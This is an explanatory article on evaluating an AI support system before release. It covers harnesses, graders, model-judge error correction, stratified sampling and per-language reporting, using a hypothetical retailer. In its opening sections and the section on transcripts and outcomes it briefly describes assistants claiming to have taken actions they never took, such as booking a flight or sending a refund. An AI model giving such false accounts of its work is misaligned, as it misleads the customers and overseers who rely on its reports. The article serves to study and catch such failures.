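# Evaluating an AI system before release: choosing cases, testing parts and whole, reporting by slice, and stating the limits

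## What a release evaluation is

A release evaluation is the testing and analysis a team does to decide whether to release a version of an AI system to its users. Teams run one before the first launch and again whenever they change something that could alter the results, such as the language model, its written instructions (the prompt) or the documents it searches. As in ordinary software testing, a tester gives the system an input and compares the output with the right answer, but language models make that comparison harder. The main reasons, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), are that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs and that two differently worded answers can both be correct. Suppliers also update their models, sometimes without announcing a new version.

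People who use an AI product rely on a whole workflow to turn their request into a result. The workflow consists of the model, the prompt, the data it retrieves, the tools it can operate, the code that connects these parts, and any steps a person performs. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes the model as the engine and the application as the complete product around it. The model and the application can fail in different ways. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service assistant might invent a refund policy, pay out the wrong refund, or claim to have taken an action it never took.

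A hypothetical retailer's support assistant handles 100,000 tickets a month: 80,000 in English, 15,000 in Spanish and 5,000 in Portuguese. It classifies each request, retrieves passages from the retailer's policies and drafts a reply. It can also issue refunds, though staff must approve the large ones. Version A is live. The team has built version B and must decide whether to replace A with it.

B might differ from A by one line of the prompt or in half its parts. Either way, the decision covers the whole workflow, including staff, because a confusing summary on the approver's screen can lead to a wrong payment even when every fact in it is right. People using a model can miss answers that the model finds on its own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that three language models working alone named a relevant condition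 in 94.9% of trials on medical scenarios, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

### Why a benchmark score does not settle the question

Suppose the company behind version B's model has published a higher score for it on a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. The score is a reason to try the model, but it doesn't answer the retailer's question, because the company didn't test the model on the retailer's tasks or with the retailer's software around it.

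Developers call that surrounding software a harness, or scaffold. It presents the tools to the model, manages what stays in its context, passes errors back to it, and sets when to retry or stop. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models through four harnesses on identical tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, two of the models solved the following numbers:

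| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |

A team that tested only under OpenHands would have picked Claude, but under any of the other three it would have picked GPT. A rerun might erase Claude's five-task lead under OpenHands, but GPT's nineteen-task lead under PI is hard to attribute to luck. Li and colleagues read the logs and traced some of the differences to mundane details. PI's command shell has no default time limit, so 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned, and the model got no error message to react to. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failing actions, which cut off 55 runs, 48 of them from a single model that kept sending the same malformed edit. Cost also varied, with GPT-6 Astra costing $4.66 a task under PI and $19.94 under DeepSeek Harness,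 where it scored lower.

Other comparisons also show scores changing with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). According to the same paper, the gains that researchers usually report as meaningful model advances are 2 to 4 points. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, is closer to the retailer's business. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's average score on τ-bench's retail tasks from 0.667 to 0.400. That is a difference of four tasks out of fifteen, so it is weak evidence by itself.

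How much this matters depends on what one wants to rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a reliability coefficient from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being compared, rather than from accidents of the test that can reorder them. Across the benchmarks analysed, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the models' figure by no more than about 0.1, because the benchmarks had tried each model in too few scaffolds. The retailer's question is easier than ranking models because a team choosing what to deploy wants to measure the effect of a lucky match between model and scaffold, which is an error for someone ranking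 models.

A release evaluation still needs the right tasks. The high coefficients hold for further tasks like those in the benchmark, and no public benchmark contains the invented retailer's returns policy or a sample of its Portuguese-speaking customers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends public benchmarks only where they are well designed and represent the application's context. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly describes benchmarks as a common instrument that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every evaluation objective. A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method organisations can use to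 build assessments around their own goals.

A release evaluation therefore tests one complete configuration, and the team has to write down which one. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how the code-hosting company tested its filter for false alarms about leaked credentials. For every test run, GitHub recorded the prompt, the model, the dataset version and the system configuration. It also changed one major variable at a time, because if the prompt and model had changed together, nobody could have told which of them had affected the result. At the invented retailer, the record would include the policy documents as they stood on the day of the test and the refund size above which staff must approve. If someone edited either one afterwards, the results would describe an earlier version of the workflow.

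### One ticket through the test

A single support ticket can illustrate most of the vocabulary of evaluation. A customer of the invented retailer writes in Portuguese that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The order record shows a payment of €40 and a delivery six days ago, and the policy allows refunds for damaged goods. The message, this context and a rule for judging the result together make a case. Here the rule might be that exactly one refund of €40 exists for the order and that the reply explains it correctly in Portuguese. Other writers call a case a task or a test item. A customer-facing application needs cases like this one, with the wording and difficulty of real requests. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns against highly artificial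 scenarios for such products.

Each attempt by the assistant at the kettle case is a trial. If the team runs version B on it five times, it has one case and five trials, and the results may differ. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that one configuration's score on τ-bench went from 0.733 to 0.867 when it was rerun without any changes. Repeated trials also reveal patterns of failure that an average hides. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that one agent may fail on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time. Developers can repair a fixed set of failures, or route those requests to a person, but this is much harder when the failures change from run to run.

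A grader judges the trial. It can be a program that looks up the refund, a person who reads the reply, or a model judge, which is a language model with written instructions for scoring the reply. One case can have several graders. For example, a program might check the €40 while a Portuguese speaker checks the explanation.

Graders can examine a trial's transcript and its outcome. The transcript is the complete record of the trial, including messages, tool calls and intermediate results. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may end the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that reads only the closing message would pass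 an agent that booked nothing. It would also pass an agent that politely told the kettle's owner about a €40 refund but never sent the payment.

Transcripts are still necessary. The Princeton researchers checked full transcripts from τ-bench against rules such as correct transaction amounts and identity verification. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested, which the final accuracy scores alone could not have shown.

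A component is a part of the workflow that the team can test separately. For the kettle ticket, the team can test the retriever, which searches the policies, by checking whether its results include the passage on damaged goods. An end-to-end test follows the ticket from the customer's message to the refund and the reply. IMDA calls these two kinds of test component testing and output testing. It uses output testing, which treats the application as a black box, to establish whether the application behaves as intended, and component testing to help find the cause when it does not.

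The kettle case also belongs to two slices, Portuguese-language tickets and refund requests. A slice is a defined subset of users or data whose results the team reports separately. Slices matter because small groups barely affect an average. If version B failed every Portuguese ticket and handled all the others perfectly, it would still score 95% on the invented retailer's traffic while failing 5,000 tickets a month.

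All of this can happen in an offline evaluation, which exposes no real user to the version under test. The team gives version B copies or imitations of tickets and connects it to a stand-in for the payment system so that no money moves. Singapore AISI asks for tools that behave as they do in production and enough isolation that a test cannot touch live systems. An A/B test, by contrast, is a live experiment. The retailer would randomly assign incoming customers to version A or version B and compare, say, how many write again about the same problem within a week. This measures what happens to actual customers, which no offline test does, but some of them receive the new version before anyone knows how it performs with real users. Anthropic also notes that results can take days or weeks to reach statistical significance.

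### New abilities and old ones

A release decision needs two kinds of test cases. Capability tests measure whether a system can do something new. If the team built version B to handle tickets that involve two orders, it needs cases with such tickets, and version A will probably fail most of them. Regression tests check that the system can still do what it did before, such as refunding a cracked kettle. Anthropic advises that capability tests start with a low pass rate, which leaves room to measure improvement, and that regression tests stay close to 100%, so that any drop suggests something broke. Once version B handles two-order tickets dependably, those cases become regression tests for version C.

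An experiment by Commey shows why an improvement on one task doesn't guarantee that the others still work. Commey appended a set of generic rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5, a small open model, without changing the model itself. On 30 cases that required the model to extract data in a strict format, passes rose from 4 to 22. On 30 cases that required answers from supplied documents with citations, passes fell from 26 to 9. A third suite, on following instructions, fell from 20 to 17. The combined total fell only from 50 to 48 out of 90, a change few teams would investigate, even though the citation feature had mostly stopped working.

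The experiment was small, using compact models on a desktop computer, cases that came partly from templates, and one trial per case. Its citation checks looked for markers and expected words but did not establish that the sources supported the answers. The results don't show how often a prompt edit does this kind of damage in larger systems, but they are a good reason to rerun the old cases after every change, even an apparent improvement, and to keep the suites' scores separate. If version B at the invented retailer resolved two-order tickets but began to misquote the returns policy, a single combined score could hide the new error.

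The team first sets its release criteria, the conditions the results must meet, because it is hard to set them fairly after seeing the scores. It then chooses the cases, tests the components and the whole workflow, and estimates how much of any difference between A and B could be due to chance. Last, it reports the results by slice and states what the evidence cannot show.

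## Setting the release criteria and grading each case

Before running any tests, a team should write down the decision it faces and the results that would settle it. GitHub's work on secret scanning is a useful example because the company has described both its criteria and its results. Secret scanning searches code for passwords, keys and tokens that developers committed by mistake. Many harmless strings look like credentials, and each false alarm wastes a developer's time. GitHub wanted a language model to examine each suspicious string in context and suppress the false alarms. It had to find out whether the model could do this while still reporting enough real leaks to be safe in a security product.

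That question involves two measures. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real credential, and recall is the share of real credentials that lead to an alert. Raising one can lower the other. In an invented example, a scanner raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real. An aggressive filter suppresses 855 of the 900 false alarms and, by mistake, 20 of the real alerts. Precision rises from 10% to 64%, but the filter has hidden a fifth of the leaks the scanner found, so recall on those leaks is 80%. A cautious filter suppresses 720 false alarms and one real alert, for a precision of 35% and a recall of 99%. Anyone comparing the filters by precision alone would pick the aggressive one, as would anyone using the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, which is 0.71 for the aggressive filter and 0.52 for the cautious one.

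GitHub ruled out that kind of trade in advance, because hiding a real credential can do more harm than showing a developer an unnecessary alert. The primary outcome was fewer false alarms and higher precision. Recall was a safety constraint: a version could go forward only if its recall fell by no more than a limit the team had already set. Latency, cost, reliability and compatibility with the production system were operating limits. Among the configurations that met all these conditions, GitHub chose the one that removed the most false alarms.

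The invented retailer can write its criteria for version B in the same form:

| Role | Measure | Version B may go live only if |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Tickets resolved correctly under the returns policy | the rate is higher than A's by more than the margin of error |
| Safety constraint | Refunds of the wrong amount or to the wrong person | there is at most 1 per 1,000 refund tickets |
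| Safety constraint | Large refunds paid without staff approval | there are none |
| Safety constraint | Correct resolution in each language | no language falls more than 3 points below A |
| Operating limit | Time to draft a reply | 95% of drafts take under 20 seconds |
| Operating limit | Cost | the average is at most €0.10 a ticket |
| Operating limit | Runs that end without a reply | they make up at most 0.5% |

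Each limit should be set at a level the retailer could accept. A 3-point fall in Portuguese means 150 more badly handled tickets a month, which in this example the Portuguese-speaking staff could take over. The same fall in English would mean 2,400 more, but English tickets are four-fifths of the traffic, so the primary outcome would almost certainly fail as well. At €0.10 a ticket, the assistant costs €10,000 a month. A criterion such as "no drop in quality" would be too vague to apply, because version A itself would often score lower on a second run.

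B must meet the safety constraints however well it does on everything else. If B's ticket resolution rate were five percentage points higher but it sent 1 refund in 200 to the wrong person, it would fail.

### GitHub's result and its limits

GitHub reran its offline evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the input or the surrounding code, and kept old configurations so that it could return to them. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to see the effect of each change. In GitHub's made-up example log, a new prompt raises precision from 0.71 to 0.75 but lowers recall from 0.78 to 0.77. A new model with the old prompt raises precision to 0.74 and recall to 0.80. A team that introduced the new prompt and model together might have seen precision and recall improve without learning that the prompt lowered recall.

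The test inputs included some of the clutter found in real code. A file might contain the string in question next to a documentation sample with a name like "example_token", and the model would sometimes give a plausible explanation of the wrong string. Clean examples with one candidate each would have hidden that fault. Reviewers read samples of the errors and sorted them by likely source: model, prompt, input, pipeline, dataset or label. If the model had reasoned about the wrong string, that suggested changing how the prompt presented the candidate. A wrong label meant correcting the data, not the system.

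After repeated rounds of this, the system produced 95% fewer false positives on the offline dataset, with recall within the limit. GitHub concluded that this evidence justified an online experiment, with the remaining risks written down, but did not claim that the 95% reduction would carry over to every production setting. It didn't publish the recall limit or the recall score, so outsiders can't tell how many real leaks the filter hid.

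The company had reason for caution, because an earlier password detector had done reasonably well on a small, hand-picked offline set but failed badly in some customers' repositories, which contained file types and structures unlike ordinary code (GitHub, *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, 2025). The team added customers' reports to its test cases. Before the general launch, it also used the improved version to rescan repositories from the public preview, without affecting their users, and compared the new alerts with the old ones.

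In another result from the same line of work, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* (2026) reports that a filter that looked at how code uses a suspicious string cut false positives by 75.76%, against a target of 65%. This was measured on alerts that customers had confirmed as false. A set containing only false alarms can't measure recall, and a filter that suppressed every alert would score 100% on it. GitHub adds that detection performance stayed strong but gives no figure. Anyone writing a constraint therefore has to check that the test set contains cases on which a version could violate it. The invented retailer, for example, needs tickets where the right refund is zero.

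Operating limits can determine whether a security filter is practical on millions of repositories. In *GitHub's model for secret detection*, Ozturkler and Fu (October 2026) reported an 86% cut in median scan time and an 11.5% rise in weighted acceptance, their measure of quality.

### Labels from production

A team with a live product already has thousands of past results that look like ready-made answers to its test cases. But in secret scanning, developers may dismiss an alert even when it was correct. For example, a developer who commits a real database key might see the alert, replace the key and close the alert. GitHub also lists accepting the risk and needing to unblock other work as reasons for closing an alert.

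If the team labels the replaced key as a false alarm, a filter that hides the alert gets credit for removing noise, and its recall doesn't drop because the key isn't on the list of real leaks. The evaluation would then reward the behaviour that the safety constraint should prevent.

GitHub recommends finding out how each label came about, whether it answers the question under test, and whether one category mixes several kinds of event. At the invented retailer, a customer who never writes again may have got the refund or given up. A refund that staff approved may have been a goodwill gesture outside the policy. If the case is graded on what the policy requires, that refund is the wrong reference answer, even though it pleased the customer. Checking every old ticket by hand would take too long, but the team can check those that involve a safety constraint or have an ambiguous record.

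### Programs, people and model judges

Each criterion also needs a grader that can measure it. Anthropic recommends using programs where they suffice, model judges where the task needs more flexibility, and people to validate the results. A program is fast, cheap and easy to debug, and it gives the same result every time. But it's also brittle. For example, a program that searches the reply for the words "damaged goods" would fail a good reply that says "arrived broken".

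Human judgement is the standard for checking the other graders, but people are slow and expensive, and two reviewers may disagree. A model judge can grade tens of thousands of free-form replies, but it makes mistakes and its verdicts vary between runs. In the retailer's table, programs can measure the refunds, the timing and the cost. A person or a model has to judge the primary outcome, correct resolution under the policy, and at any useful scale it will probably be a model.

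The instructions to a model judge affect how often it makes mistakes. Anthropic suggests grading each quality separately, with a clear rubric, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, since it would otherwise have to guess.

The team also has to decide how to combine verdicts. A weighted average allows partial credit, which is informative during development because an assistant that identifies the problem but can't issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. An average would be a mistake for the refund constraint, because a warm tone could then make up for a wrong amount.

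GitHub treats a judge's verdict as another prediction and uses it mainly to decide which cases people should review. The judge grades clear, low-risk cases. People review cases where its confidence is low, where its verdict differs from the label or the tested system's output, or where an error would be serious. They also check a sample of the confident verdicts, because the judge and the tested model can agree for the same wrong reason.

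### Faulty cases

A grader can apply a rule perfectly and still produce a wrong score if the case is faulty. Anthropic gives two tests for whether a case is sound. First, two experts in the field, working independently, should agree on whether a result passes. Second, the case should have a reference solution, a known correct result that passes all the graders, to prove that the case is solvable and that the graders accept a correct solution.

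The kettle case passes the first test only if the policy is clear. If the policy allows refunds for "goods damaged on arrival" and the customer wrote six days after delivery, one expert might ask for a photograph and another might refund the customer at once. The team would have to add a photograph to the case or clarify the policy, because otherwise the score would partly reflect which expert wrote the answer key.

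Reference solutions catch faults of a more mechanical kind. An audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in only one place. Anthropic also describes tasks that told agents to reach a stated score but passed them only if they exceeded it, so agents that followed the instruction scored worse than agents that ignored it. Those tasks came from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When one of today's strongest models fails a task in all of many trials, the task is more often broken than too hard.

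The benchmark CORE-Bench shows how much such faults can matter. An agent receives the code and data of a scientific paper and must reproduce specific results. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the benchmark team's own account, reports that moving the model to Claude Code, a less constrained scaffold, raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%.

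The grading faults remained even though the benchmark's builders had run every task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a statistical range around their own results. For some tasks their three runs agreed exactly, so the range had no width and the grader failed answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic cites an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader expected 96.124991…. Other tasks had more than one valid reading, or the agent used a correct method that the builders hadn't expected. The team regraded eight answers by hand and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

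Nobody had noticed most of this because the best agents scored around 20% when the team built the benchmark, and they rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. A release team faces the same problem whenever a new version is much better than the old one. If version B at the invented retailer settles a two-order ticket with one combined refund, but the grader expects two refunds, B will fail cases it handled well.

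Graders also make mistakes in the system's favour. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, at one point counted empty responses as successes. A team that rereads only the failed trials will miss these mistakes, so it should also read a sample of the passes.

### Measuring a model judge's errors

A team can correct a broken case once it finds it, but a model judge will keep making some errors, so the team has to estimate how often. Two rates describe these errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge passes a good reply, and specificity (Sp) is the probability that it fails a bad one. Human experts working from an agreed rule determine which replies are good or bad.

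Let p be the true pass rate, the share of replies that are good. The judge passes a fraction Se of these, which contributes Se × p to the score. The remaining 1 − p of the replies are bad, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two gives:

observed pass rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives observed = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives:

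p = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The correction requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad replies equally often, and its score contains no information about p.

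Lee and colleagues show that a judge with a sensitivity (Se) of 0.9 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.7 gives a raw score that is too high when the true pass rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. This happens because a poor system has many bad replies that the judge can pass by mistake, while a good system has many good replies that it can wrongly reject. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions of a system, the raw scores still show which version is better, but the difference between them is multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which makes it smaller.

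*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from the music-streaming company Spotify, shows what happens when the judge's accuracy differs between versions. The example fits the invented retailer. Version A truly resolves 63% of tickets correctly and version B 65%, a gain of 2.0 points. The judge's specificity is 0.95 for both versions, but its sensitivity is 0.90 on A's replies and 0.87 on B's, perhaps because B writes in a style that the judge scores lower.

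| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 63.00% | 65.00% |
| Good replies the judge passes | 0.90 × 63 = 56.70 | 0.87 × 65 = 56.55 |
| Bad replies the judge passes | 0.05 × 37 = 1.85 | 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 |
| Observed pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The judge's scores show a loss of 0.25 points. If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, they would have shown a gain of 1.7. Such differences in accuracy can have ordinary causes, and Schultzberg points to the documented tendency of language models to favour their own text. If version B uses a model from a different company than A did, the judge may be related to the model in one version but not the other.

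Testing more tickets doesn't help, because it only makes the team surer of the wrong answer. A larger sample reduces the error from which tickets happened to be in it, so the result gets closer to −0.25. If the team graded 1,000 separate tickets for each version, the result would still depend mostly on chance, and B would come out behind about 55% of the time. With 100,000 tickets each, B would come out behind 87% of the time, and with a million, almost always.

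Human labels on both versions' replies do help, because the team can use them to measure the judge's sensitivity on each version. Experts mark a sample of A's replies and a sample of B's, and the team calculates what share of the good replies and what share of the bad ones the judge passed in each sample. Using each version's own rates, the correction gives (0.5855 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 63% for A and (0.5830 − 0.05) / 0.82 = 65% for B, which recovers the gain of 2.0 points. If the team labels only A's replies and uses A's rates for both, it gets 62.7% for B. This correction makes the comparison slightly worse, because the apparent loss grows from 0.25 to 0.29 points.

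A team with no labels for B can still calculate how uncertain its result is. If it knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by no more than three points between versions, then by Schultzberg's formula the observed loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

Real models produce larger reversals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but grades from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and a second judge's grades put it 11.5 behind. Mistral Large was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with Se + Sp − 1 at 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's answers. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels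 moved the estimated difference to −33.0 points. Correcting each model's scores separately gave −0.2, with an uncertainty range from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

Fiedler found that a different method, PPI++, did better. It starts with one version's pass rate on the human-labelled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's score on the large test set and its score on that sample. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is worse, and with a bad enough judge the estimate uses only the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ got the direction right but its estimate was too large, at +14.9 points.

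These results bear on a disagreement about whether a team can reuse labels. Lee and colleagues favour the classical correction because it stays valid when the labelled sample has a different mix of good and bad replies from the test set, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is good. That would let a team measure its judge once and apply the rates to every later version. In Fiedler's data, however, this condition doesn't hold between models. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judges' accuracy didn't clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind. For a release decision, it is safer to assume that a new version needs its own labels, because the judge will be reading different replies.

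A precise correction needs many expert labels. Suppose the invented retailer has 100,000 judged replies for each version and experts label 400 of each, on different tickets. The corrected gain is 2.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give. The 800 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.7, so using the judge helps, but far less than readers might expect from 200,000 verdicts. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 2,400 labels per version.

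With 400, the team can rule out a loss of more than about 3 points but can't show a gain, so version B misses the primary criterion in the retailer's table. The team can pay for more labels. It could also have decided at the start that a version that adds two-order tickets may go live if it loses no more than 3 points overall. The same evidence would then have been enough.

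## Choosing cases that represent real use

If version B passes 90% of a set of test cases, the invented retailer can expect a similar pass rate on real tickets only if the cases resemble what its customers send. A team that calls a test set representative should be able to say what it represents by naming a population, a period and a unit of counting. The retailer might choose all support tickets in its three languages from the latest full month, counted by ticket.

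The choice of unit alone can change the result. Suppose 90 customers send one message each, and ten customers send ten each because the assistant keeps misunderstanding them. A random sample of messages would show a failure rate of about 53% (100 of 190), while a random sample of customers would show 10%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed recorded ChatGPT conversations through new OpenAI models and sampled them by user turn. Sampling by turn suits their aim of estimating misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, but it wouldn't show what share of users encountered any. The retailer's primary criterion concerns resolved tickets, so the retailer should sample tickets.

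Cases drawn from a long period cover seasonal changes, but cases from a short, recent period are closer to those the new version will handle. Williams and colleagues used a long period and later suspected that a recent one would have been better, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. That comparison is uncertain because the models' instructions changed during those months. A shop that releases a new version in December might add last December's tickets as a separate set, since few of November's tickets concern unwanted gifts.

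### From the traffic to a sample

A sampling frame is the list from which a team draws its sample. The retailer would list every route by which tickets arrive, such as the web form, email and the app, and then write down what the list leaves out. Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, employees, business customers and requests made through the programming interface. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process, so they describe their estimates as most representative of the traffic that remained after all these exclusions.

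The retailer would have similar gaps, and missing attachments could be a serious one because customers with broken goods send photographs. Suppose tickets with photographs make up 5% of traffic, and version B resolves 52% of them correctly and 92% of the rest. The true rate is 90%, but a frame that leaves out tickets with photographs gives 92%, however many tickets the team tests. People who gave up before sending anything are harder to include because they left no ticket. The team may still be able to count them, or count the opted-out customers by language without reading what they wrote. If the team can't fill a gap, it has to narrow its claim to the tickets it could sample.

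Next the team removes duplicates. If a customer presses "send" twice, the team keeps only one of the two records. But if 2,000 customers ask where their parcel is, it keeps all 2,000 tickets, because merging them would make rare questions look more common than they are. When the team splits its cases into a development set and a final test set, it keeps near-copies in the same set so that it doesn't tune the system on near-copies of final test questions.

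To draw the sample, a program gives every ticket in the frame a random number and takes the 1,000 tickets with the smallest numbers, so each ticket has the same chance of selection. A person who picks typical tickets from the queue by hand tends to pick clear ones. The team should save the random seed, the date and the list of exclusions with the dataset version so that somebody else can repeat the draw.

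### Dividing 1,000 cases among three languages

A simple random sample of 1,000 tickets would contain about 50 in Portuguese on average, but it could easily contain 40 or 60. In stratified sampling, the team fixes these numbers in advance by dividing the frame into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample of a set size from each.

If the team allocates cases in proportion to traffic, it gets 800 in English, 150 in Spanish and 50 in Portuguese. Suppose that version B's true pass rates are 93%, 84% and 60%. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's pass rate and the true one, due to which cases happened to be drawn. For one language with true pass rate p and n cases, it is:

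SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

For Portuguese, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points. The retailer's criteria allow a fall of no more than 3 points in any language, so 50 cases provide very little evidence of whether version B meets them. The team could instead test 400 English, 300 Spanish and 300 Portuguese tickets. This would cut the Portuguese standard error to 2.8 points, which is still nearly the whole allowance but makes the test far more useful.

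The second allocation has a catch. With those pass rates, version B would pass about 372 + 252 + 180 = 804 of the 1,000 cases, and a team that reported 80.4% would understate the true rate by almost ten points. It has to weight each language by its share of traffic, W, before adding:

overall pass rate = Σ W × (pass rate in that language)

0.80 × 93% + 0.15 × 84% + 0.05 × 60% = 90%

The standard error of this weighted rate is:

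SE = √( Σ W² × p × (1 − p) / n )

| Cases (English / Spanish / Portuguese) | SE overall | SE English | SE Spanish | SE Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 150 / 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 400 / 300 / 300 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 720 / 194 / 86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Moving 400 cases from English to other languages makes the overall figure 0.16 points less precise. Most teams with a criterion for each language should accept that loss.

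The last row uses Neyman allocation, a classical rule that minimises the standard error of the overall rate. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) states it, each stratum receives cases in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p × (1 − p)) for a pass rate p. Groups with pass rates near 50% get extra cases because their results vary most. In this example the rule hardly improves on proportional allocation, and even a simple random sample would have had a standard error of only 0.95. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also found modest gains on a set of exam questions, where proportional allocation reduced the squared error to about 91% of that of plain random sampling and an approximation of Neyman's rule reduced it to about 84%. The retailer's main reason to stratify is therefore to learn how the system performs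 in Portuguese.

Neyman's rule also needs pass rates, which are unknown before the test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates them from a pilot of ten cases in each stratum, then allocates the rest of the budget accordingly. If all ten pass, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule would allocate no more cases to that stratum, even though ten passes don't show that every case would pass. The method therefore adds half a pass and half a failure, turning 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a minimum number of cases per stratum. The retailer could skip the pilot and use version A's past results, with a minimum number of Portuguese cases.

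### Keeping hard cases apart

A team can use the same reweighting to study rare, costly requests. Suppose 2,000 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly tickets ask for large refunds. A random sample of 1,000 tickets would include about 20 of them. The team can instead put these tickets in their own stratum, draw 200 at random and give the result a weight of 2%. More generally, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten tickets in the total. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for rare misbehaviour, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up among a million.

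The correction works because the team knows each ticket's chance of selection. Nobody knows that chance for a case an engineer added because it had broken the system. Such cases belong in a targeted set, which teams usually run often during development. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) describes these sets as small, often 100 or more examples, covering core features, past bugs and known edge cases, and contrasts them with samples of live traffic.

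Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* describes one such set, for an example app that designs website themes. Of its 30 inputs, 8 are clean requests, 16 are tricky ones with typos or missing information, and 6 are malicious or unethical. If the app passes all the clean inputs and half of the others, it scores 19 out of 30, or 63%. At the same pass rates, it would handle 97.5% of real requests correctly if 95% of them were clean. The overall score therefore depends on how many hard cases the set includes.

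A targeted set of test cases may not show whether a model's behaviour is improving in real use. OpenAI keeps a collection of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the real rate of a category of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, results on those prompts correctly predicted the direction of change 7 times, about as well as chance. Replaying randomly chosen conversations predicted it correctly 12 times.

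The retailer should therefore report two results: an estimated pass rate with its uncertainty for the representative set, and a count for the targeted set, such as "59 of 60 passed," with a description of the failure. If version B passed 90% of 1,000 representative cases and half of 200 hard ones, combining the two sets would lower its score to 83% without any change to the product, and the score could change again whenever someone added another hard case.

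A targeted set also needs cases where the system should not do what is being tested. Anthropic learned this while building web search into its Claude app. If the tests had contained only questions that required a search, a model that searched for everything would have passed. The team included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. They revised both the prompts and the tests many times to get the balance right.

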